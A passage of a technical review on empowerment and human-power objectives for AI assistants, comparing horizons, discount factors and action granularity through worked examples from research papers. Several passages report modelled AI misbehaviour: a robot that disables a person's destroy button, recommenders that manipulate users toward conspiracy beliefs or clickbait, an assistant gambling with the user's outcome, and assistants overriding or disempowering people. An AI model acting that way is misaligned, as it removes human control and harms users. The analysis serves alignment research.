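The same paper shows that it matters which part of the horizon gets longer. Anthony and colleagues built a maze based on Pac-Man, in which three ghosts hunted the player along the shortest routes. The player could predict the ghosts fairly well and was not told to survive. Anthony and colleagues measured how many steps it took before a ghost caught it. They ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of n from 1 to 4 and m from 0 to 4.

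When m was 0, raising n from 1 to 4 made no difference to survival. The player chose the sequence that contributed most to its present empowerment, and being caught by a ghost counted as an outcome like any other. Dying in one corner of the maze and dying in another were distinguishable outcomes, so present empowerment gave the player no reason to avoid either.

Even a one-step forecast improved survival, and each further step improved it again. The player cannot act once caught, so a sequence that ends in its death adds no further futures. When m was above 0, a larger n generally helped too. From one starting position, the player needed a combined horizon of three or four steps to survive for long, and the benefit of a longer forecast levelled off when n was larger.

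The result bears on the premise that only the end of the window counts, because a longer window does not help an agent avoid ruin if the agent treats every end state as equally good. The pole balancer avoided this problem because it scored the states its pushes would lead to instead of the state it was already in. In the maze, a longer forecast made the player more careful about irreversible loss, the opposite of what the rule predicts.

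The player's care sometimes took a form that a person would probably call reckless. When no other ghosts were near, it moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was directly behind it. A ghost in that position is completely predictable, which increases the player's control over what happens next. Anthony and colleagues note that the player can also let itself be caught at any time, and the measure counts this as one more thing it can do.

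### Gains that come before the costs

The rule assumes that an intervention's drawbacks come before its benefits. When an action helps at once and does harm later, a longer horizon counts against it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this for AI systems that can change what people want. It does not use empowerment, but its problem has the same structure, because the systems maximize total reward over a fixed number of steps.

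The paper separates three effects of a longer horizon. First, it makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. Second, it gives later gains more time to outweigh an early loss. In one example, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist takes a single step but becomes worthwhile only from the third step onwards. Third, it makes the system account for long-term harm. With a one-step horizon, a recommender system always shows clickbait, which gets more attention now but loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon avoids this, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

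Heitzig and Potham describe a similar case involving human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A robot opens a series of boxes containing switches that each control some aspect of the world, and hands the useful ones to a person. If the share of switches that can cause destruction rises from box to box, the expected later loss from opening another box eventually equals the immediate gain. A robot that considers the later loss has a reason to stop there, but one that considers only the immediate gain would continue.

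The chance of ruin can produce the same reversal. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that collect rewards and must stop when their budget reaches zero. One of their examples is an assistant whose budget is a user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one costs 20 and a very dissatisfied one costs 100. The assistant can choose among three responses:

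| Response | Possible results | Expected reward | With a budget of 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

In the last column, the assistant cannot lose more than the 10 it has, so a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20. It therefore gives the very detailed answer, which has the worst possible result for the user. If many rounds remain, losing the user also means losing all later rewards, so the assistant asks for more detail until its budget is above 20 and a dissatisfied user would no longer end the conversation.

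Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that agents with small budgets take the risky action when the end is close enough, and gave conditions under which they favour survival. These conditions are easier to meet when the horizon is long. In one numerical example, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 steps. The horizon's effect is probably weaker for n-step empowerment. The agents in the paper add up rewards over time, so the value of staying alive can grow in proportion to the time left, whereas an n-step score grows only with the logarithm of the number of end states.

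### Counting the options on the way

An objective that adds up power over time also changes what happens in the example with the wall, because the five lean steps now count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes an objective of this kind, with an additional penalty for periods of low power. For a single person with P bits of power at each step, and leaving out discounting, the long-term score is

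−log₂ of the sum, over all steps, of 2^(−ηP)

The parameter η sets how strongly the objective avoids dips. With η = 1, a step at 2 bits adds 1/4 to the sum, a step at 4 bits 1/16 and a step at 6 bits 1/64. A larger sum means a lower score, so one step at 2 bits lowers the score as much as four steps at 4 bits. For the wall, the table compares this score with the n-step score and a plain sum of bits. The last column gives the largest chance of permanent helplessness that each score allows at a very long horizon. For the scores with η, this assumes that the objective averages the sum over the possible results before taking the logarithm.

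| What the objective counts | Shortest horizon at which it favours knocking down the wall | Largest chance of failure accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bits at the last step only | 6 steps | 1/3 |
| Sum of bits over all steps | 11 steps | 1/3 |
| Dip-averse score, η = 1 | 26 steps | 1/21 |
| Dip-averse score, η = 2 | 86 steps | 1/273 |

A long horizon still favours the intervention when it is certain to work, but the objective now allows almost no risk of failure. A designer who wants more caution about ruin can therefore get much more of it by changing how the objective adds up power than by shortening the horizon. However, the objective then also recommends against good gambles. With η = 2, it would recommend against quadrupling a person's options if the chance of failure were 1 in 200.

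Caution can also come from allowing for human error. In another of the paper's examples, a person tells a robot to do A or B, which ends the interaction. The person chooses wrongly 10% of the time, and the robot decides how many times to ask for confirmation. A robot that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because that measure does not account for such mistakes. Heitzig and Potham's robot does ask, even when it considers only the person's power at the present moment.

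How often the robot asks for confirmation depends on the person's discount factor, which sets how much value a goal loses when the person reaches it later. Under the paper's formula, the robot asks for no confirmations at a discount factor of 0.9, one at 0.99 and two at 0.999. At a higher discount factor, a delay takes less value from the person's goals, so a second check is more worthwhile. In this case, a longer horizon for the person's goals makes the robot more hesitant about an irreversible act.

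### Which features decide the direction

Short horizons favour caution and long horizons favour intervention if intervening scores lower than leaving things alone at short horizons, then overtakes it as the horizon lengthens and stays ahead. This happens when the intervention removes options early, opens up more of them later, and is available only now, in a world that otherwise stays much the same.

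If the intervention is hard to undo, being able to wait can make the curves cross a second time, as with the box and the wall. A danger such as spreading lava lowers the curve for doing nothing, so the curves cross at a shorter horizon. An action whose harm comes late, such as showing clickbait, has the higher curve at short horizons and the lower one at long horizons.

Sometimes the curves never cross. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine once, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display. If it skips the inspection, it can keep changing a digit on the display by pressing buttons. The paper proves that an agent that maximizes its average or discounted empowerment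 over time skips the inspection at every horizon n. The inspection tells the agent about an alarm it can't influence, so no horizon is long enough to make up for losing control of the display. If the inspection had let the agent prevent a fire, for example, a long enough horizon could have favoured it.

A designer therefore can't predict whether changing the horizon will favour caution or intervention without knowing the world in question. The designer has to estimate both curves, including what would happen if nobody intervened and whether the chance to intervene would still be there later. A computer can count the states for a box in front of a doorway, but for an intervention on a whole society, the curve for leaving things alone may be as uncertain as the curve for intervening.

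## Replacing the cut-off with a discount factor

In the wall example, extending the horizon by one step changes the recommendation from leaving the wall alone to knocking it down. A discount factor replaces the cut-off that causes this reversal with a gradual decline in the weight given to later steps.

Ji and colleagues do this by having an observer check on the agent at a random moment, with the discount factor γ as the chance that the agent continues for another step. Discounted empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's plans to the state the observer sees:

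E(s) = max I(plan ; S_K | S₀ = s), where K = k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹

The average of K is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. (Ji and colleagues count from zero, so their averages are one step shorter.) At 0.99, half of the observations come within 69 steps, but more than a third come after step 100. A cliff 101 steps away therefore lowers the score, and one 300 steps away lowers it by less.

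Schneider and colleagues use the same name for a different formula. They compute ordinary n-step empowerment at every horizon up to the length of an episode, multiply each value by the discount factor once more for each extra step, and add them up. For an agent that commits to its actions in advance, this sum is never smaller than the random-time score, once the weights are rescaled to add up to one. This is because the sum uses the best plan for each horizon separately, as if the agent knew when it would be observed. Without that knowledge, the agent may be only halfway to its destination when the observation comes.

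The discounted sum can also still rank cells after their scores saturate. In the corridor and hall behind door B, every cell has the same score from 14 steps onwards. Those horizons add equally to every cell's total, so the ranking depends only on the first 13 steps, however close the factor is to 1. This may be why Schneider and colleagues found that their agents' later learning depended on n but hardly on the discount factor, which they fixed at 0.95. Their 32-step map was already almost flat, so giving long horizons more weight would change little. There is no reason to expect the same insensitivity to the discount factor in a world with one-way doors, where scores can differ at every horizon.

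### The wall at different discount factors

Leaving the wall alone gives 4 bits at every horizon, and knocking it down gives 2 bits for five steps and 6 bits afterwards. In a discounted sum, the first five steps carry a share 1 − γ⁵ of the total weight. Knocking down the wall therefore scores higher when

2(1 − γ⁵) + 6γ⁵ > 4, which means γ⁵ > 1/2, or γ > 0.87.

The random-time version gives the same threshold if the four lean states differ from the 64 new ones, because the observer can then see whether the lean period is over.

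The condition γ⁵ > 1/2 means that the discount weight takes more than five steps to halve. By this measure, an intervention that lowers empowerment by 2 bits for a while and then raises it by 2 bits permanently is worthwhile if the period of lower empowerment is shorter than that half-life.

Discounting also makes the agent's tolerance for risk change gradually. With n-step empowerment, the largest acceptable chance of permanent helplessness jumps from zero to 1/3 between five and six steps. With the discounted sum, this chance is zero at a discount factor of 0.87, 8% at 0.9, 21% at 0.95 and 31% at 0.99, and approaches 1/3 as the factor approaches 1.

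All of this assumes that the agent must knock the wall down now or never. If it can wait, the discounted sum favours waiting at every discount factor. Waiting leads by at least 2 bits at each of the first five horizons, trails by less than 2 bits at the sixth, and leads again from the seventh onwards. Earlier horizons weigh more than later ones, so the deficit at the sixth can't outweigh the leads before it. The discounted agent therefore never knocks the wall down, whereas the n-step score favours doing so when the horizon is exactly six steps.

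### A discount factor needs a step length

A discount factor is meaningless without a specified step length. A factor of 0.99 per day is equivalent to 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.03, per year. If each step becomes m times as long, a designer has to raise the factor to the power m to discount the future at the same rate.

| Discount factor per step | Reach if a step is a second | Reach if a step is a day | Reach if a step is a year |
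|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 seconds | 10 days | 10 years |
| 0.99 | 100 seconds | 100 days | 100 years |
| 0.999 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 1,000 years |

The rule that the reach is 1/(1 − γ) steps works well only when the step is short compared with the reach. A discount factor of 0.99 a day gives a reach of 100 days, but the equivalent factor of 0.03 a year gives about one year, because with yearly steps the observer can't look until the first year is over.

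If each of the five lean steps in the wall example lasts a year, the threshold of 0.87 a year corresponds to 0.9996 a day. An agent with a factor of 0.99 and yearly steps gives what happens after the lean period 95% of its full weight, so it knocks the wall down. With daily steps, the same factor reduces that weight to about one part in a hundred million, and the agent leaves the wall alone. A factor of 0.99 reported for a robot that moves several times a second is therefore no guide to the right factor for a system that makes one decision a month.

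### Goal-attainment power

Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power has one discount factor, γₕ, for how soon a person can reach their goals and another, γᵣ, for how soon the person's power matters to the robot. A single discount factor would not distinguish between the two.

The measure begins with a set of goals the person might have. A goal is a set of states, and the person attains it by reaching any one of them. In the version in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the person's capability C to attain a goal g from state s is

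C(s, g) = 1 if s already fulfils g, and otherwise γₕ × the expected value of C(s′, g) at the next state s′.

If the world ends without the goal, C is zero. The expected value comes from a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, including their mistakes. A goal that the person is certain to reach in t steps has a capability of γₕᵗ. The person's individual power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(s, g)^ζ

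Here ζ is a number above 1 that gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones, and the paper argues for ζ = 2. A person who can attain any of k goals immediately and without fail has log₂ k bits, the same as under the counting rule for empowerment.

The exponent ζ also shortens the horizon. With ζ = 2, a goal t steps away adds γₕ²ᵗ to the sum, so at a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 50 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Without the exponent, a goal 100 steps away would count for the same amount.

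In the two-door example, suppose that each cell is a possible goal and the person never makes mistakes. With ζ = 2, the small room behind door A gives the person more power when γₕ is below about 0.85, and the corridor behind door B gives more when γₕ is higher. A factor of 0.85 has a reach of just under seven steps, which is close to where n-step empowerment changed its recommendation. The discounted version does take account of the walk down the corridor, since each step makes the cells in the hall less valuable.

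Two more formulas combine the power of several people and add it up over time:

P = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξI)

L = −log₂ of the expected value of (the sum, over all future steps t, of γᵣᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ

The first gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, and a larger ξ strengthens this effect. In the second, η is the same aversion to dips as in the earlier comparison, and ρ sets how strongly the objective avoids uncertainty. The earlier *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* has both discount factors and a similar chain of formulas, which it connects to a list of desired properties.

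The same γᵣ can lead to different recommendations depending on the other parameters. With one person, ξ = ρ = 1 and the usual numbers for the wall, the objective recommends knocking the wall down when γᵣ is above 0.956 if η = 1, and above 0.988 if η = 2. The threshold for the plain sum of bits was 0.87. At γᵣ = 0.95, the plain sum therefore recommends knocking the wall down, while both dip-averse objectives recommend leaving it up.

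The robot's discount factor, γᵣ, also affects whether people can switch it off. *A Fair Objective* considers a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one to pause it and one to destroy it. Each working button gives the person another choice, but pressing the destroy button ends the robot's help for good. If the chance that the person presses either button in a given step is small compared with 1 − γᵣ, the robot leaves both enabled. If the chance of destruction is large compared with 1 − γᵣ, the robot disables the destroy button and usually leaves the pause button working. It disables the destroy button because it expects the person to have more power with its help, but the person can then no longer get rid of it. Raising γᵣ to make the robot give more weight to people's long-term power can therefore also lead it to disable the destroy button.

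### What the axioms settle

The paper derives much of this from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable measure should meet. Six of them concern C, including requirements that a person's capability depend only on the probabilities of what happens, and that it be 1 only if the goal is already fulfilled. Under the second requirement, a goal one step away must have a capability below 1, so delay lowers capability. The paper's reason is that goals can become irrelevant over time. Impatience about the person's goals is therefore an assumption, though a plausible one.

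The six axioms don't imply that each step of delay reduces capability by the same fraction. They leave open two increasing functions in the formula for C, and the paper uses the simplest ones as a "pragmatic choice". The choice matters a great deal for distant goals. For example, a rule that replaces the expected capability x at the next state with x/(1 + 0.01x) also satisfies all six axioms. Under this rule, a goal that can be reached with certainty in t steps has a capability of 1/(1 + 0.01t). After one step, this is almost the same as applying a factor of 0.99. After 1,000 steps, it leaves 1/11 of the original value, whereas the constant factor leaves about 1/23,000.

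The robot's discount factor has firmer support. Other axioms establish that the objective adds up a separate contribution from each moment, and a condition called prefix independence then fixes how the weights change over time. It says that if two futures begin with the same level of power, that shared beginning doesn't affect which is better. The weights must therefore change by the same ratio at each step, which gives γᵣᵗ. A further axiom, called impatience, says that a future improves when two consecutive levels of power are swapped so that the higher one comes first. This forces γᵣ below 1. Without it, the robot could weigh all times equally, or even give more weight to later ones. The paper assumes a finite world, where the sum would be finite even without impatience, so the axiom is a judgement about what the robot should care about rather than a mathematical requirement.

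None of the axioms fixes the value of either discount factor. They constrain how the objective ranks possible futures, and a γᵣ of 0.5 satisfies them just as well as one of 0.9999. They also refer to steps without defining how long a step is, so they could hardly determine a per-step discount factor.

The paper's appendix has two suggestions relevant to the value of the discount factor. If the objective adds up each person's power over time before combining the totals across people, the weight on a person's later power could reflect their life expectancy. The second suggestion is that, to discourage dependence on the robot, it can plan as if it might break down, with a chance per step greater than 1 − γᵣ. At γᵣ = 0.99, that is more than 1% per step. With a much smaller chance, most breakdowns would come too late to affect the robot's plans.

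### How patience changes the number of confirmations

The robot that asks for confirmation before doing A or B illustrates the effect of γₕ. It commits in advance to k rounds, one order followed by k − 1 confirmations, and each round takes one step. The person makes a mistake in each round with probability ε. If all k rounds agree, the robot obeys. Otherwise, the process starts again. The robot's own discount factor, γᵣ, is zero.

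In one pass through the rounds, the person gets the intended result with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ and the wrong one with probability εᵏ. Adding up the possible numbers of passes, the person's capability to get what they want is

C = γₕᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γₕᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

With an error rate of 10% and a factor of 0.99, this gives 0.891 for one round, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The robot therefore chooses two rounds, an order and one confirmation. The confirmation reduces the chance of a wrong result from 10% to about 1.2%. Another would reduce it to about 0.14%, but the discount for the extra delay would outweigh the improvement.

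For patient people, the paper gives the approximation

k ≈ ln(1 − γₕ) / ln ε

This is the number of rounds, k, at which εᵏ equals 1 − γₕ. Further checks stop being worthwhile roughly when the chance of making the same mistake every time is as small as the loss from waiting one step. At a 10% error rate, each additional 9 in the discount factor adds a round, so 0.9999 gives four. At a 1% error rate, it takes two more 9s to add a round. The approximation is less accurate for people who make many mistakes. With a 30% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 3.8 rounds, but the full formula gives three because long sequences of checks often fail by accident and have to start over.

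The number of confirmations also depends on how long each one takes. If the person's goals lose 1% of their value per day and a confirmation takes a day, the robot chooses two rounds of confirmation. If a confirmation takes a minute, the discount factor per step is about 0.999993 and the robot chooses five rounds. A designer who fixed the discount factor at 0.99 per step would get two rounds in both cases.

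The result also relies on mistakes being independent of each other, as when someone presses the wrong key. A person who has misunderstood what A does will probably confirm A every time, so further rounds would only cause delay.

### How assistants set the horizon

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with a reward that included the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight. In one of their grid worlds, heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. When the assistant used the empowerment objective, the person always reached the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. When the assistant instead tried to infer the goal from two candidates and one of them was correct, the person also always reached it, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the person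 failed 45% of the time, often because the assistant had put a block on the goal.

Twenty people also flew a simulated lunar lander with help from a copilot. They landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included empowerment, compared with 17% when it didn't. Computing channel capacity would have been too slow, so the copilot instead used the spread of the lander's positions at the end of ten random runs.

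Du and colleagues call the horizon "a hyperparameter", a setting the designer chooses before training. In simulation, they searched for the best weight on empowerment between 0.00001 and 10, but they report no such search for the horizon. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the person and hovered, which kept its options open but prevented landing. The weight and the horizon probably interact, because longer random runs usually spread the final positions further apart, which makes the bonus larger even at the same weight.

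*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) criticises earlier assistants for modelling empowerment over only one time step. This is fair of measures that stop at the next state, but it does not quite fit AvE, whose definition uses a whole sequence of actions. The paper's own measure is how much a single action reveals about the state at a random later time. The discount factor sets the distribution of that time, as it does for Ji and colleagues. A long horizon here delays the observation but does not increase the number of choices whose effects the measure counts together.

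They also replace channel capacity with what Ji and colleagues call effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a person really takes and what follows. It therefore depends on the person's habits, like the first measure in the example of the two buttons and the lamp. The assistant maximizes a discounted sum of this quantity over time:

the expected sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ × I(human action at t ; later state | state at t)

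The factor γ appears in this objective twice, once explicitly and once in the timing of the later state. Raising it therefore lengthens both the horizon over which empowerment is measured and the assistant's planning horizon. With only one factor, a designer can't specify an assistant that plans years ahead for someone whose goals are mostly short-term, but Heitzig and Potham's two factors make this possible.

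Myers and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the square root of this objective is at most a constant times the person's average reward. High empowerment then guarantees the person some reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over the states and that the person can eventually reach every state. It gives no threshold for γ, and a person with little empowerment may still get a high reward.

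In experiments, their assistant matched AvE in a grid with two blocks and did much better with five, seven or ten, where AvE did worse than random actions. It also helped a simulated cook in the video game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant together averaged 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted randomly and 5 when it used AvE. These comparisons support the learning method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because the two assistants also estimate empowerment differently and the main experiments don't compare different values of γ.

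The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained uses the same objective with γ set to zero, so its horizon is formally one action. But the horizon makes little difference in their model of the task. The programmer and the assistant can only add to the text, so the word the programmer writes now stays in every later version and is as easy to read off after a thousand steps as after one. The training method also uses an upper bound, the uncertainty about the programmer's next word, which is the same for every γ.

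This system uses a probability threshold in place of a horizon. The assistant learns to continue the text for as long as a language model gives the whole continuation a probability above 2^(−η), where η is the threshold in bits (unrelated to the η in the formula for L). Because the threshold applies to the whole continuation, dividing the text into shorter pieces should hardly change the result, which is an advantage over a discount factor. However, the threshold depends on how predictable a choice is, not on how much the choice matters. A variable name may be hard to predict but unimportant, and an obvious-looking line may commit the programmer to a bad design.

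Ellis and colleagues used very different thresholds in their two main tests. With simulated programmers, they set η to 0.32, which allows only continuations with a probability of at least 80%. With one pair of models, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of 554 competition problems, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative assistant. For the study with 18 people, they chose η = 4 because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. This setting allows continuations with a probability as low as 6%. People accepted 8.1% of this assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the baseline's, and its suggestions were about half as long. The pilot partly tested the setting, but it showed what people liked while solving short puzzles, and a setting chosen that way may not suit a large program that others will have to maintain.

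In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give their assistant two separate time settings. The user's effective empowerment is measured over the next H steps, and the assistant maximizes the discounted sum of these scores over an episode. The assistant can move boxes in a grid that the user shares with a bystander. The bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective, even when the layouts stayed the same.

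Neither a larger H nor a larger discount factor would add the bystander to the objective, and an assistant that looks further ahead may just find more ways to help its user at the bystander's expense. The two settings also affect whether an act counts as harm, because Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's loss with the same discounted sum. Suppose an assistant blocks a passage for a while and then opens a wider one. At a low discount factor, the bystander's early loss outweighs the later gain, but a high discount factor can reverse this.

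## Action granularity: step length, bundled actions and number of alternatives

The designer must decide what counts as one action before counting or discounting steps. Crossing a room can be described as one action, ten paces or thousands of muscle movements, and each description gives the person a different list of alternatives.

### The same ten seconds in different steps

Jung and colleagues treat every possible sequence of n short actions as a single higher-level action. Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions each second. Ten one-second steps then give the same empowerment as one ten-second step, provided that the ten-second actions include all 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) sequences of one-second actions. One designer could report n = 10 and another n = 1 for the same measure, so n can be interpreted only if the step length and the available actions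 are also known.

In practice, designers seldom evaluate every possible action sequence. For a simulated bicycle with five actions, Jung and colleagues made the agent hold each action for four simulation steps, so looking 12 simulation steps ahead required 125 sequences instead of about 244 million. Computation fell by an even larger factor, because in their method it grows with the square of the number of sequences.

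This kind of bundling can change what the measure recommends. Suppose the agent at the two doors always looks ten seconds ahead, but must move in one direction or stay still for the whole of each step. If it reaches a wall, it stays there until the step ends.

| How the ten seconds are divided | Behind door A (small room) | Behind door B (corridor and hall) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 1 second | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 40 cells, 5.32 bits |
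| Two steps of 5 seconds | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| One step of 10 seconds | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 2 cells, 1.00 bit |

The agent takes door B if it can turn every second, and door A if it can turn only every five or ten seconds. Most of the hall's cells are useful only to an agent that can stop or turn partway, so choosing a bundle length means assuming how finely the agent can steer.

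*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) raises a related objection, that a state's score can depend on whether the horizon n is odd or even. Suppose a courier at a depot can go to either of two villages and must then return. After an odd number of steps the courier could be in either village, which gives one bit, and after an even number the courier is always at the depot, which gives zero. The score therefore never converges as n grows. If the designer bundles each round trip into one step, the score is zero at every horizon, even though the courier chooses a village on every trip. The paper suggests that counting whole paths instead of end points might fix such cases.

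Motors have no natural step length. Salge and colleagues discuss a pendulum whose motor applies a chosen acceleration for a fixed time before the next choice. A longer step lets the agent look further ahead but makes their fast method of calculating empowerment less accurate, because it relies on a push twice as strong having twice the effect. Depending on the step length and the limit on the motor's power, the agent swung the pendulum up and balanced it, kept it swinging back and forth, or left it hanging.

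The power limit plays the same role as the number of actions on a grid. In Salge and colleagues' formula, an agent divides its power among the independent directions in which it can push the state, and each direction contributes ½ log₂(1 + gain × power), where power is the share given to that direction. Suppose one state has a single direction with a gain of 10, and another has two directions with a gain of 4 each. With a total power of 1, the first state scores 1.73 bits and the second 1.58. With a power of 10, they score 3.33 and 4.39 bits. Salge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the pendulum, where a strong motor made the bottom position attractive because the agent could get anywhere from there without careful manoeuvres.

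Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, suggest that the step length itself need not matter much. They fixed the horizon for a pendulum at half a second and repeatedly made the steps four times shorter, and the highest score approached a definite value. Their agent has a fixed energy limit for the whole half-second, so shorter steps do not let it push any harder, and observation noise blurs outcomes that are almost the same. A designer who states the horizon in seconds and the agent's strength in physical units can therefore make the step length nearly irrelevant, at least for weak pushes, which their approximation assumes. It is less clear what would replace the energy limit for a list of things a person might do in a year.

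### When the agent acts and when the outcome is read

Raising n gives the agent more actions and also delays the observation. Tiomkin and colleagues separate these effects in a generalized empowerment with separate settings for how long the agent acts, the gap before observation starts, and when observation ends. Ordinary n-step empowerment has no gap and uses only the final state. They compared it with two versions in which the agent gets a single push, one that uses the state much later and one that uses the whole path after the push. All three swung a pendulum up and balanced it, reaching the top after roughly 13, 10 and 10 seconds respectively.

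The distinction made little difference to the pendulum, but it reverses the ranking at the two doors. Suppose the observation always comes after 100 steps. An agent that acts throughout has 6.13 bits of empowerment in the lobby and 5.91 in the hall, as before. If it can act only in the first step and then has to wait wherever it is, the hall ranks higher, because a cell in the middle of the hall offers five outcomes (2.32 bits) and the lobby offers three (1.58 bits).

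For people, the acting time represents how often they can revise a decision. A voter acts on one day and lives with the result for years, while a tenant on a short lease can move again. An assistant that assumes a long acting time will give little weight to a bad start, because it counts all the corrections the person could still make. That is reasonable for the tenant but probably wrong for the voter.

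### Duplicates, near-duplicates and added actions

If someone adds a second red button to the room with the lamp, the person's empowerment is still one bit, because the observer sees only red or green and the person can reach that maximum without the spare button. If the observer can also see which button the person pressed, the three buttons give log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An exact duplicate of an action therefore adds no empowerment, but a trivially different action adds as much as an important one if the state description records the difference.

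This protection against duplicates comes from maximizing over patterns of choice. Methods that skip the maximization lose it, as in the earlier case of 100 actions of which 99 lead to the same state. The lunar-lander copilot that measured the spread of ten random runs can be distorted in the same way. A person with ten commands that all mean "hover" and one that means "land" would look nearly powerless.

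Adding a genuinely new action can determine what the agent does. Jung and colleagues also simulated an acrobot, a two-link robot that swings from a bar. It could push at full strength in either direction, which is enough to swing up but not to hold a handstand. So they added a third action called "balance", a controller that calculates the right push and is useful only very close to the handstand. The agent then swung up and balanced. Nobody told it to do so, but giving it an action designed for balancing comes close to specifying that goal.

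### Keeping only a few sequences

The number of action sequences also makes empowerment hard to compute. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still computes it by listing every sequence, and each extra step multiplies the length of the list by the number of actions. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv thought it implausible that any animal does this. Their agent examines all short sequences but remembers only a few.

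Their method first computes ordinary n-step empowerment, which gives the best probability for each action sequence. The designer then sets how many sequences the agent may keep. A compression technique called the information bottleneck sorts all the sequences into that many groups, preserving as much information as possible about where they lead, and the agent keeps one sequence from each group. In Anthony and colleagues' later version, it keeps the sequence that contributes most to the information about the final state.

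When an agent can keep only a limited number of action sequences, it drops redundant ones first. In one grid, an agent with four moves had 64 three-step sequences that led to only 16 places. When allowed to keep 16 sequences, it kept one for each place, so it could still reach them all. When allowed only 12, it dropped the four places that were easiest to reach. On an open grid, those would be the cells next to the start, because nine different sequences lead to each of them.

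Anthony and colleagues then cut the 4,096 possible six-step sequences to four. The remaining four usually ended in places that only one of the 4,096 sequences could reach, and they very often included one that went through a doorway. The method selected the doorway because the places beyond it were hard to reach in any other way, and a useless remote corner has the same advantage. They say that this preference may or may not be desirable.

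A little noise improved the selection of action sequences. Without noise, two neighbouring destinations are as distinct as two distant ones, so the four sequences did not always lead into four different rooms. When each action had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the possible end points of sequences with nearby destinations overlapped, so the agent favoured destinations further apart. In several cases it used one of its four moves to push against a wall on its way through a doorway, apparently to avoid drifting off course.

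An agent can search further ahead if it stores fewer action sequences. If it keeps one sequence for each place it can reach, and extends only those, it still finds every reachable place in a world without chance, because what it can do next depends only on where it is. On an open grid with five actions, it finds all 221 cells reachable within ten steps by checking 3,350 extensions instead of 9.8 million sequences. Keeping even fewer sequences shrinks the search further but can lose options. Anthony and colleagues built 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, keeping 16 after each round, which cut the search from about 1.07 billion sequences to 33,792. The agent still reached the far ends of the four main directions and more than half of eight further corner points. However, each round selects sequences by how distinct their results look after its five steps, so it can discard the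 start of a route that would have been useful later.

A limit on memory also removes differences between scores, because an agent that keeps four sequences can never have more than two bits. Every place with at least four distinguishable outcomes therefore scores the same. At ten one-second steps, both doors would score two bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the hall. Anthony and colleagues accepted this limitation in the first paper, where they gave up ranking states and used the method only to select actions. They suggest that there is rarely a correct number of sequences or strategies to keep.

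### How many options to offer a person

An agent with impoverished empowerment remembers few options but uses them without error, whereas people can pick the wrong item from a long list. Channel capacity ignores such mistakes, so adding an option never lowers it, and raises it whenever the option leads to a new state. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out that a robot that maximized channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible.

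Under goal-attainment power, which counts the goals a person can reach and how reliably, the best menu has a finite size. Heitzig and Potham's model has k items, each of which fulfils a different goal. The person gives the item they want a weight of eᵇ and every other item a weight of 1, and chooses in proportion to the weights, so b measures reliability. The chance of picking the intended item is

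q = eᵇ / (eᵇ + k − 1)

and the person's power is log₂(k × q^z), where z is the extra weight on reliable goals (ζ in the earlier formula). More items raise k but lower q. The two effects balance at

k = (eᵇ − 1) / (z − 1)

which is about 19 for b = 3 and z = 2. The table uses those values.

| Items on the menu | Chance of getting the intended item | Channel capacity | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
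| 2 | 95% | 1.00 bit | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 bits | 1.80 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 3.32 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 bits | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 bits | 1.51 bits |

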